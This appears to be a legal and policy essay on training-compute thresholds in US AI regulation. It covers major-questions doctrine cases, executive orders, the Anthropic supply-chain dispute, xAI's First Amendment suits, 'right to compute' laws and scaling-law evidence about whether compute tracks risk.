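The U.S. Supreme Court divided over the doctrine in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. In 2025 President Trump used the Act to impose tariffs of at least 10 per cent on goods from every trading partner, and the rate on most Chinese goods at one point reached 145 per cent. The Court held by six votes to three that the Act does not authorize any tariffs.

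Roberts applied the major questions doctrine in a part of his opinion that only Gorsuch and Barrett joined. He called it "telling" that no president had used the Act for any tariff in its half century. Presidents had regularly used it for other purposes, such as blocking imports of diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone, and had relied on other statutes for tariffs on goods such as car tyres and washing machines. He also noted the government's estimate that the tariffs would reduce the national deficit by $4 trillion. He rejected the arguments that emergency statutes are exempt from the doctrine and that tariffs are exempt because they affect foreign relations.

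The long non-use persuaded six Justices, who joined a different part of the opinion. In that part, Roberts cited *Bunte Brothers* and wrote that the failure of every earlier president to find this power in the Act "is strong evidence that it does not exist". The Justices divided over whether the claim's novelty should also raise the standard of clarity the Act had to meet.

Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, reached the same result by ordinary interpretation. The relevant sentence of the 1977 Act has nine verbs, such as "regulate" and "prohibit", and eleven objects, such as "importation" and "transfer". These combine into 99 possible actions, and none of the 98 besides "regulate importation" raises revenue. When Congress lets presidents impose tariffs, it uses words such as "duty" and adds limits, for instance a maximum of 15 per cent for 150 days. A president who could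 impose unlimited tariffs under the 1977 Act would never need to obey those limits. Kagan added that, as far as anyone had suggested, none of the eight presidents between 1977 and 2024 had even considered using the Act for tariffs.

Gorsuch replied that this was the major questions doctrine under another name, since Kagan too relied on the novelty of the claim and the size of the power. She denied it. Under her method, the past non-use of a power helps a court find the best reading of a law, but cannot defeat a broad grant of power that Congress plainly made. She had accused the Court of using the doctrine to defeat such grants in *West Virginia* and *Nebraska*.

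Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting with Justices Thomas and Alito, denied that the power was new. In 1971 President Nixon imposed a 10 per cent tariff on most imports, and an appeals court upheld it under an earlier statute that used the same phrase, "regulate ... importation". In 1976 the Supreme Court allowed President Ford's fees on imported oil under a law about adjusting imports. Congress passed the 1977 Act soon afterwards and kept the earlier statute's phrase. Kavanaugh also thought it odd to read the Act as letting a president block every import from China but not charge a one-dollar tariff. Regardless, he would not apply the doctrine in foreign affairs. Roberts answered that Nixon had originally cited other laws, and that government lawyers turned to the earlier statute only when someone sued. He wrote that one cautious ruling by a specialised court did not give the phrase a settled meaning.

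The formula for the value of silence also applies to presidents. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of the eight had a 25 per cent chance of using the power if it existed and a 2 per cent chance of wrongly claiming it if it did not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.98^8 / 0.75^8, or about 8.5, which raises the probability that the power is lacking from 10 per cent to 49 per cent. But presidents had other tariff statutes, so they had less need for this one. If that lowered the 25 per cent chance to 10, the ratio would be only about 2 and the probability would rise to 18 per cent. The strict limits in the other statutes support the 25 per cent figure, because they gave presidents a reason to look for a way around them.

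The split in this case would give little help to an agency that based a domestic AI rule on an old statute. The three dissenters voted for the president, but Kavanaugh, who was one of them, called the doctrine important and rejected its use mainly because of the law's history and its connection with foreign affairs. Counting the dissenters along with Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, six Justices accept the doctrine in some form for domestic rules.

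### Executive Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act at the start of the Korean War. Its best-known provisions let the president put military orders ahead of civilian ones and pay companies to expand production. It also lets the president gather information, and Executive Order 14110 depended on this power.

The order required the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a model above the threshold. Companies had to report their training activity, security measures and safety-test results, and who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a finished model). Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. The thresholds applied until the department set its own.

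The department ran a pilot survey in early 2024. That September, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule, which kept the 10^26 figure and required quarterly reports from companies that were doing such training or planned to within six months. The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. It argued that the armed forces would come to depend on these models, so the government needed to know whether American industry could supply them and whether they were reliable and secure.

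Critics thought this went well beyond the 1950 Act. A Republican-led House subcommittee held a hearing in March 2024 titled "White House Overreach on AI". Critics mainly argued that Congress wrote the law to help the government obtain goods for national defence, whereas the order monitored the safety of commercial products that the government had not asked anyone to make. The Act allows the president to demand information that is "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act itself, or to study whether industry can support national defence. A test of whether a chatbot helps people make biological weapons measures a danger to the public and does not obviously measure industrial capacity. Critics could also say that no earlier president had used the Act to continuously monitor a new consumer technology, and that Congress was considering AI bills at the time but had not passed them. Roberts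 had held that kind of fact against the agency in *West Virginia*.

The government's best answer was the text of the Act, which lets the president obtain information and require reports from "any person", by regulation, subpoena or other means, and defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department had also used the power for decades to survey industries. In 2011, while looking for Chinese espionage, it made telephone companies including AT&T and Verizon list the foreign equipment in their networks and disclose any suspicious hardware they had found. Those companies ran commercial services, and the questions were about security rather than output.

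Whether the order was new therefore depends on how broadly the power is described. Officials had used it many times if it is described as surveying industries that matter to defence, but never if it is described as supervising the safety of AI. Since there were no earlier models of this size to report on, the better comparison is with how officials treated other technologies, and the 2011 survey is a fairly close match.

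The defence was stronger than the objections for most of what the order required. The Defense Production Act expressly mentions reports, whereas the 1977 emergency law does not mention tariffs. Paperwork for 15 companies is hard to describe as a matter of vast economic significance, though the subject was political. Like the hospital mandate in *Biden v. Missouri*, the order extended an existing practice to a new problem. Its weakest part was the continuing duty to hand over the results of safety tests. A court could have rejected that duty while upholding the questions about capacity and security, especially after the Supreme Court ruled in June 2024 that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

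A cap on training compute would have had much less legal support. The power to require reports does not include the power to forbid the reported activity. A president who used the Act to ban large training runs would face the same objections that defeated the tariffs.

No court resolved this dispute. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalized its proposed rule. A later president who revived the reporting duty would face the same dispute, though the 2024 pilot survey would be a small precedent.

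### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration also used a compute threshold in export controls. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The rule exempted 18 close allies from most of its limits on advanced AI chips, capped how many chips most other countries could buy without special approval, and kept existing bans on sales to countries such as China. It also required, for the first time, a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

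Opponents, with the chipmaker Nvidia among the most vocal, said the rule would hurt American companies and push buyers towards Chinese suppliers. The legal objection was that Congress had meant to keep particular goods from dangerous buyers, not to let officials ration computing power among friendly countries. This objection concerned the rule's breadth, and the rule was far more significant economically than the reporting duty under Executive Order 14110.

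But the authority for the rule was also clearer. The 2018 Act expressly lets the executive control exports of goods, software and technology for national security and foreign policy reasons, and officials had for decades restricted computer exports by processing speed. Kavanaugh's view that the doctrine has no place in foreign affairs would protect such a rule. Roberts rejected that exception for tariffs, partly because the president has no peacetime tariff power of his own, but accepted that Congress may intend to give presidents wide discretion in other areas of foreign affairs and national security. A challenge would also have been hard to bring, because the 2018 Act exempts most export control decisions from the usual rules on judicial review. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the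 rule and not enforce it.

### First use against an American company

A 2026 dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also involved a new use of existing statutes, though it did not concern training compute. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and this designation excluded its products from defence work. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, found only one publicly reported earlier use of either law. Judge Rita Lin noted in the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* that officials had never applied one of them to a domestic company.

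On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Detailed accounts of the ruling describe a dispute about a definition, and do not report that first use against an American company counted for either side. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a system. Judge Katsas held that Anthropic did this, whatever its motive, when it trained Claude to refuse certain tasks. The closest Anthropic came to arguing from novelty was its claim, recounted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind, not an American company with no ties to foreign adversaries.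 (CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case.) Judge Henderson agreed in dissent that Congress had aimed the law at deliberate and deceptive subversion.

Judge Lin had set aside the designation under the second law in August. She found that it was unlawful retaliation and that this law covers only threats from an "adversary", a term that did not describe a company openly enforcing its contract terms. The appeals court accepted that the narrower wording could lead to a different result. Non-use would have been weak evidence in any case, because officials had barely used a law less than eight years old against anyone. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

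### Why a new statute avoids the objection

Every challenge under the major questions doctrine claims that Congress did not grant the power in question. Challengers cannot make that claim if a legislature has written the threshold into a statute to regulate AI. The federal doctrine also does not apply to the three state laws because it concerns powers Congress has delegated to the executive, not laws that states enact for themselves. Companies can still argue that such laws violate the Constitution.

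A federal law such as the FRONTIER Act would have the same advantage. It would let an official raise the threshold but not lower it, which resembles the tariff statutes Roberts approved of because the power is explicit and limited. Congress must also give officials some guiding principle when it delegates power, but this requirement is lenient. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that lets a federal agency decide how much telephone companies must pay into a subsidy fund, as long as the amount is sufficient for the purposes Congress listed.

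The protection covers only what the legislature wrote, so legislators face a difficult choice about how much to specify. An exact figure such as 10^26 leaves little room to dispute an agency's authority, but it may soon be out of date. A general power to "address risks from advanced AI" would last longer, but the first official to use it for something costly and unexpected would have to show that Congress had clearly authorized that use. If an agency in 2045 relied on an old reporting statute to forbid a training run, its opponents could point out that nobody had read the law that way for twenty years.

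## Free speech, interstate commerce and "right to compute" challenges

A company that sues to block a new AI statute cannot argue that officials applied an old law too broadly, so it has to argue that the statute violates a specific provision of the Constitution. AI companies have relied mainly on the First Amendment, and the outcome of these cases depends largely on which standard of review the court applies.

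A state regulates developers' speech when it requires them to publish safety frameworks and reports, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*. A duty that involves no speech, such as guarding a finished model against theft, would ordinarily get only rational basis review.

### Three standards for compelled disclosure

Courts start with strict scrutiny when a law tells someone what to say, and few laws survive it. They apply intermediate scrutiny to commercial speech, such as advertising. Under the test from *Central Hudson* (1980), the state must show that its law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on advertisements that encouraged people to use more electricity.

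*Zauderer* review is the most lenient. It lets a state compel a commercial disclosure that is "purely factual and uncontroversial" if the disclosure reasonably relates to a substantial interest and does not unduly burden the speaker. The standard is named after an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no fee if they lost. In 1985 the Supreme Court let Ohio require him to add that they might still owe court costs.

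Judges disagree about how far this lenient test extends. Some would confine it to correcting misleading advertisements, while others have applied it to cigarette warnings and to labels showing where meat comes from. They also disagree about what counts as controversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, upheld a city's rule requiring shops to warn customers about radiation from phones kept in a pocket. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have since struck down cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and for the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists dispute the risk. A compulsory warning that an AI model might help cause mass deaths would meet the same objection. The state AI laws avoid that objection by letting developers describe the risks in their own words.

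### xAI's challenge in California

The first major test of an AI disclosure law concerns California's AB 2013, which has no compute threshold. It requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the system's training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including who owns the datasets and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law compels speech, takes the company's trade secrets without compensation and is too vague to follow.

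On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to issue a preliminary injunction suspending the law for xAI while the case continued. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between competing models. xAI claimed that California really wanted to influence what Grok says, but the language it cited about biased data came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and nothing in the statute had that aim. Bernal applied *Central Hudson* rather than the more lenient *Zauderer* test because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he still saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. Later evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to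 consumers or that the law demands too much.

The takings claim failed at this stage because xAI described the industry in general terms and did not show what made its own datasets valuable secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries, and xAI has since posted one that lists broad categories of data. According to Mondaq, the claim could grow stronger on one point, because AB 2013 also covers systems released before it passed. California's SB 53, which does have a compute threshold, is less vulnerable to a takings claim because it lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

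Bernal rejected the vagueness claim because the list of topics explains what a "high-level summary" must contain, and because xAI had no trouble using the word "dataset", which it called unclear, in its own complaint. A compute threshold would be even harder to challenge as vague, because a developer can tell whether it has used 10^26 operations. Companies could still dispute which operations count when one firm adapts another's model.

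The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited their court's recent decisions on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. But one of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). AB 2013 remains in force.

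### Facts and judgments

In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon drug price disclosure law against a First Amendment challenge. The court treated economic information about particular drugs on the market as commercial speech and did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied.

The climate decision, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, came nine days before the xAI hearing and matters more for safety frameworks. It concerned two California laws. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The reports must cover emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, and later those from their suppliers and customers. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change.

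The Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and energy use, because these figures are factual, matter to investors, and don't require a company to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and accepted studies finding that mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7 to 8 per cent, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The court held that the duty to report other companies' emissions was not commercial speech and probably failed strict scrutiny.

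SB 261 probably failed too, because it made companies predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and say how climate change should affect their strategy. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the objection was that companies had to make subjective, value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject, within a framework the state prescribes.

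The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction in 2024, when it blocked a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court accepted that a company's existing policies might be commercial speech, but held that its opinions about those policies and its reasons for them were a different kind of speech (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*, 2024).

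By this reasoning, the duty to report safety incidents is fairly secure, because it covers events that have already happened in the developer's own operations. The same is true of the duty to disclose a new model's release date and supported languages. An assessment of catastrophic risk is much more like the climate risk reports, because the developer must predict uncertain events, using the state's definition of catastrophe, on a subject that divides both scientists and politicians.

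Safety frameworks fall between these two. A developer could argue that having to write one forces it to give an opinion on how dangerous AI is. The state could answer that a framework describes the company's procedures for its own product, much like the existing policies that the 2024 decision treated more leniently. But the commercial connection is weaker than in xAI's case, because safety frameworks mainly protect people who may never use the model, while AB 2013 helps customers compare products.

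*Sanchez* also creates a problem for legislators who chose disclosure because it burdens developers less than other rules. The court applied strict scrutiny and said California could have encouraged voluntary climate reports or regulated emissions directly. An AI company could similarly point out that the largest laboratories were publishing safety frameworks before any law required them, and that a state can order specific precautions without compelling speech. Strict scrutiny of disclosure could therefore push states towards heavier regulation.

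The decision may not last. It was a preliminary ruling by two votes to one, and Judge Bennett, who dissented in part, would have blocked all of SB 253. Bennett argued that emissions figures do not become commercial speech merely because investors find them useful, according to The National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*. The ruling also does not bind the federal courts that would hear challenges to the New York and Illinois laws. The federal appeals court for New York has applied *Zauderer* to calorie counts on restaurant menus, so the RAISE Act may face less strict review than SB 53.

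### What each standard would mean for a compute threshold

No court had ruled on a compute threshold itself by early December 2026. If a developer challenged one of the three state laws, the standard of review would affect how the court judged both the disclosure duties and the threshold that triggers them.

| Standard | Duties above 10^26 operations | The number |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Duties that involve no speech almost certainly stand | Almost certainly stands |
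| *Zauderer* | Incident reports and basic facts about models probably stand; risk assessments may be too controversial to qualify | Probably stands, since it spares smaller developers |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Factual reports probably stand if the state can show that they help | An approximate number may be enough, but the state needs reasons for it |
| Strict scrutiny | Frameworks and risk assessments probably fall | The state must explain why it exempts models that may be just as dangerous |

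Exempting smaller developers helps the state under intermediate scrutiny, because a law that applies only to a few large companies is less likely to demand more than necessary. In *Sanchez*, the court allowed the basic emissions reports despite the $1 billion revenue threshold. Under strict scrutiny, the same exemptions hurt the state because they suggest that the law does not serve its stated purpose. California's video game law was struck down partly because it did not cover other violent media.

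Even under intermediate scrutiny, California would have trouble supporting SB 53 with evidence. The state could cite years of research on whether emissions reporting works, but SB 53 has applied only since January 2026. Legislators cannot yet show how much incident reports improve AI safety, though they can explain why the reports should help.

xAI wants strict scrutiny for AB 2013. In Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the law, judged xAI's chance of winning "probably pretty low" but thought a loss for California would endanger AI disclosure laws nationwide. The article also points out that intermediate scrutiny would itself encourage lawsuits, which could suspend disclosure duties while models grow more capable.

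### "Embarrass the future"

A cap on training compute would raise a different speech question because it would not compel anyone to speak. Developers would have to argue that training a model is itself a form of expression. Even if a court agreed, it would probably apply only intermediate scrutiny, because a limit on the number of operations applies regardless of the content of a model's output.

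*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is the closest Supreme Court precedent for that approach. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and unanimously upheld the law as a way to keep data on 170 million Americans from the Chinese government. It accepted Congress's prediction about how China might use the data, even if China had not yet done so. This reasoning helps legislatures that act before a disaster, although courts give Congress more latitude on national security than they would give a state on AI safety.

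The unsigned opinion ruled for the government but also urged caution about new technology. It quoted Justice Frankfurter's 1944 advice that judges applying settled rules to new inventions should take care not to "embarrass the future". Frankfurter was writing about aeroplanes, in a case the government also won, which upheld Minnesota's tax on an airline's whole fleet.

This caution tends to help a law's defenders, because a court that declines to announce a broad new right usually leaves the statute in place. It is less useful to a government that wants a broad ruling, such as one holding that the First Amendment never protects the design of AI models. The Court described its analysis in *TikTok* as narrow, which limits how far a state could rely on it.

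### Colorado and the Justice Department

xAI made the argument that design is expression in a second case, against Colorado. A 2024 statute, SB 24-205, required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how those systems treat people of different races, sexes or other protected groups. In April 2026 xAI claimed that compliance would force it to retrain Grok to express the state's views on fairness. It cited *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about what to display as expression, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). The argument is stronger against a law about a model's output than against one that counts operations.

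The company also argued that the statute was vague, burdened interstate commerce and violated equal protection by exempting systems that companies use to increase diversity. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, raising only an equal protection claim, The National Law Review reports. This was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the executive order of December 2025. The department's claim would be of little use against a compute threshold, which does not classify people by race or sex.

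The court has not ruled on any of these claims. Three days after the intervention, a magistrate judge approved an agreement that paused enforcement, and on 14 May the governor signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189. The replacement removed many of the disputed provisions and may make some or all of the claims moot, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state attorney general scheduled a hearing on the detailed rules for 26 October, as Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. Under the agreement, xAI has 28 days after the final rules to ask for an injunction.

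A third xAI lawsuit challenges Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of real people. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a judge denied an injunction in September 2026, mainly because the company had waited three months to sue, and xAI has appealed.

### The interstate commerce argument

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. Under the dormant Commerce Clause, courts have long inferred from this power that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it excessively, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. xAI, a Nevada company with headquarters in California and no Colorado office, complained that Colorado's law applied to any system that affected even one resident, wherever the developer worked. A developer that trained its model in Texas could object similarly to Illinois's threshold.

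The main obstacle to an interstate commerce challenge is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly confined sows, although almost all the pork its residents ate came from other states. Farmers argued that California was in practice dictating how people raised pigs in Iowa. All nine Justices rejected the idea that a state law is nearly always invalid if its main practical effect is to control business elsewhere. The farmers had conceded that the law did not favour Californian producers, which removed their best argument. The AI laws do not favour local companies either, and California's threshold falls most heavily on developers based in the state.

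A challenger can still rely on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law that treats everyone alike is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The farmers lost on this claim too, by five votes to four. Some Justices in the majority thought judges had no way to weigh money against animal welfare, while others thought the farmers had not shown a large enough burden. Six Justices wanted to keep some form of the test.

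AI developers would struggle to argue that conflicting state laws burden interstate commerce while those laws demand similar things. New York and California set different deadlines for incident reports, which means extra paperwork, but a company can meet both. The argument would be stronger if two states imposed requirements that no company could meet at once. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois rule that lorries must have curved mudguards, partly because Arkansas required straight ones.

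A state cap on training would be more vulnerable than a reporting duty. A state could probably forbid training within its borders, and perhaps the sale there of models that exceeded its limit, as California did with pork. But *Ross* does not protect a law that punishes a company for training a model in another state if the company never offered the model locally, because such a law would directly regulate conduct outside the state's territory.

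### "Right to compute" laws

Opponents of AI regulation have also asked legislatures to create a right that courts have not recognised. Montana enacted the first "right to compute" law, Senate Bill 212, in April 2025. The law treats limits on the private ownership or lawful use of "computational resources" as infringing the rights to property and free expression. Any such limit must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The law defines these resources to include almost any tool for processing information, from a laptop to a data centre.

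Montana's "right to compute" test is in effect strict scrutiny, applied to conduct that would otherwise get rational basis review. If Montana adopted a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the state would have to show that the cap was necessary, and its lack of experience with larger models would count against it. A duty to report incidents might not be subject to the test at all, because a developer that files reports can still use its computers as it likes.

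The Montana law also lists interests that qualify as compelling, such as preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and dealing with nuisances from data centres. The list does not include large training runs, but it is not exhaustive. The law has an AI safety rule of its own, which requires anyone who lets an AI system control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy.

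The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators, has promoted a model "right to compute" bill, and legislators introduced similar measures in states such as Ohio and New Hampshire. New Hampshire's was a proposed constitutional amendment, which needs the support of two-thirds of voters. Such a right would be as new as the thresholds it is meant to block, so its supporters, like defenders of thresholds, rely on broad descriptions of older principles, in their case property and free expression.

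An ordinary statute like Montana's constrains cities, counties and state agencies more than it constrains the legislature, which can repeal it or later pass an exception. An amendment to a state constitution would bind the legislature too. Neither can stop Congress, because valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, including state constitutions. Montana also cannot release a company from another state's rules. A developer in Billings that offers a frontier model to Californians has to comply with SB 53, and Montana's law does not forbid it to comply.

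## The evidence that training compute tracks risk

Supporters of a 10^26 FLOP threshold have to show that training compute is a good enough sign of danger, because they can't point to past disasters. Their case is weaker now than in 2024, when the first detailed defence of thresholds appeared, because developers have learned to build some of the most capable models with less compute than legislators expected. Training compute still helps regulators decide which developers to watch.

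### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) gave the first full defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They asked what a regulator needs from a metric for choosing which models to examine more closely, and found that training compute meets most of those needs. It rises with a model's capabilities, and therefore roughly with its risks. A threshold based on it is hard to evade, because a developer that uses the same methods with less compute gets a weaker model. They also argued that compute can be estimated early, that outsiders can check it without revealing trade secrets, and that the threshold keeps costs low for small firms. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which Heim wrote with Matteo Pistillo and two others, lists much the same advantages.

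Training compute can be estimated before a model is trained, and this advantage is the hardest to replace. A regulator who wants a developer to protect a model against theft from the first day, or to plan its tests in advance, needs a figure that early.

Heim and Koessler made a weaker claim, calling compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for large-scale harm. In their scheme, crossing the threshold leads to notification and testing, and the test results determine which precautions the developer must take. They would let a law require some precautions based on compute alone, as long as the developer could drop them later if they proved unnecessary.

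Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that regulators rely on the compute totals that developers report, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. Cloud companies hold records that could help. Researchers have also trained software to recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against a developer trying to disguise the work.

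### What scaling laws predict

The link between compute and capability rests on scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors shrink as developers make it larger and train it on more data. Researchers measure the errors as "loss". If a model gave the actual next token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and its overall loss is the average over a long text it has not seen before. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly and predictably as training grows. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined the relationship in 2022:

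L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, as in the formula C ≈ 6ND. E is the loss that no amount of training can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The researchers estimated E and the other constants from some 400 training runs: E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

If a developer divides its compute optimally between parameters and data, the removable part of the loss shrinks in proportion to C^−0.15, so ten times as much compute removes about 30 per cent of it. With these constants, the total loss is about 1.85 at 10^25 FLOP and 1.80 at 10^26.

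The curve has no step, so nothing about 10^26 marks the point where models become dangerous. It also predicts only how well a model guesses text. A slightly lower loss might bring no important new skill, or it might bring the ability to find flaws in software, and the equation can't be used to predict which. Whether a new skill becomes a danger depends on the developer's safeguards, who can use the model and how well potential victims can defend themselves.

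Supporters of compute thresholds can still cite past observations. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, from autumn 2024, argued that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear in such models first. Later events gave this some support. Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI in July added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help people make biological weapons. Both companies were among the developers with the most compute. But neither published how much compute it had used to train its model, so these cases are better evidence for watching the leading developers than for any particular threshold.

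### Efficiency and the falling price of a capability

The policy analyst Dean Ball argued in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in 2024, that thresholds work against the economics of AI. American law regulates banks differently according to their size, and banks generally want to grow. Compute, by contrast, is a cost that companies already want to cut, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

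Ball thought legislators would face two bad options. If they kept raising the threshold to match the largest models, the law would cover only a few big companies, which already tested their models, while smaller developers would soon reach the same abilities with less compute. If they left it at 10^26, cheaper computing would eventually bring much of the industry under government oversight. He accepted that reporting requirements for the largest training runs might "give policymakers some peace of mind", and reporting is most of what American states later required.

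Heim and Koessler replied that efficiency improves gradually and that a developer cannot escape a law just by choosing to be more efficient. Companies have also tended to spend the savings from efficiency on more capable models, so the largest training runs kept growing even as methods improved. This answers the objection that developers could evade the law, but a fixed threshold can still go out of date.

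How fast that happens depends on how quickly efficiency improves. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Epoch AI, a research group, separates the effect of better software from that of more compute by comparing models' test scores with their training compute. It attributes to software the improvement that extra compute does not explain.

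Let C₀ be the compute that a capability needs today and h the time in which efficiency doubles. After t years the same capability needs

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

If efficiency doubles every year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP now will need 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP in three years. That is one-eighth of the state threshold and just above the EU's.

| Efficiency | Compute needed after three years | Time until the need falls below 10^25 |
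|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 years |
| Doubles every eight months | 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.2 years |
| Quadruples every year | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.7 years |

President Biden's order set the figure of 10^26 in October 2023, so the three years in the example have already passed.

The table may exaggerate how quickly small developers catch up. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues reproduced many of the important improvements in small experiments and could explain only a small part of the gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. Most of the rest came from methods that help more as training grows, especially the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A company with a modest budget therefore gains less from better methods than one that has a lot of compute.

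### How many models cross the line

Anthropic supplied the strongest evidence against the state threshold on 4 December 2026. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported a disclosure by McCandlish, one of the company's founders. He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of AI. He attributed many recent gains to better algorithms. The training compute he described includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong.

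Under the state definitions, a model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a "frontier model", even if its developer has trained larger ones. McCandlish said that the rules had already failed to cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, because they rely on this threshold alone.

Vladimir Nesov, an outsider who replied to the LessWrong post, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but now thinks several of them took less than 10^26. He believes the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded that number. If he is right, Anthropic is still a "frontier developer" under the state laws, but many of its models are exempt from the duties that apply to individual releases.

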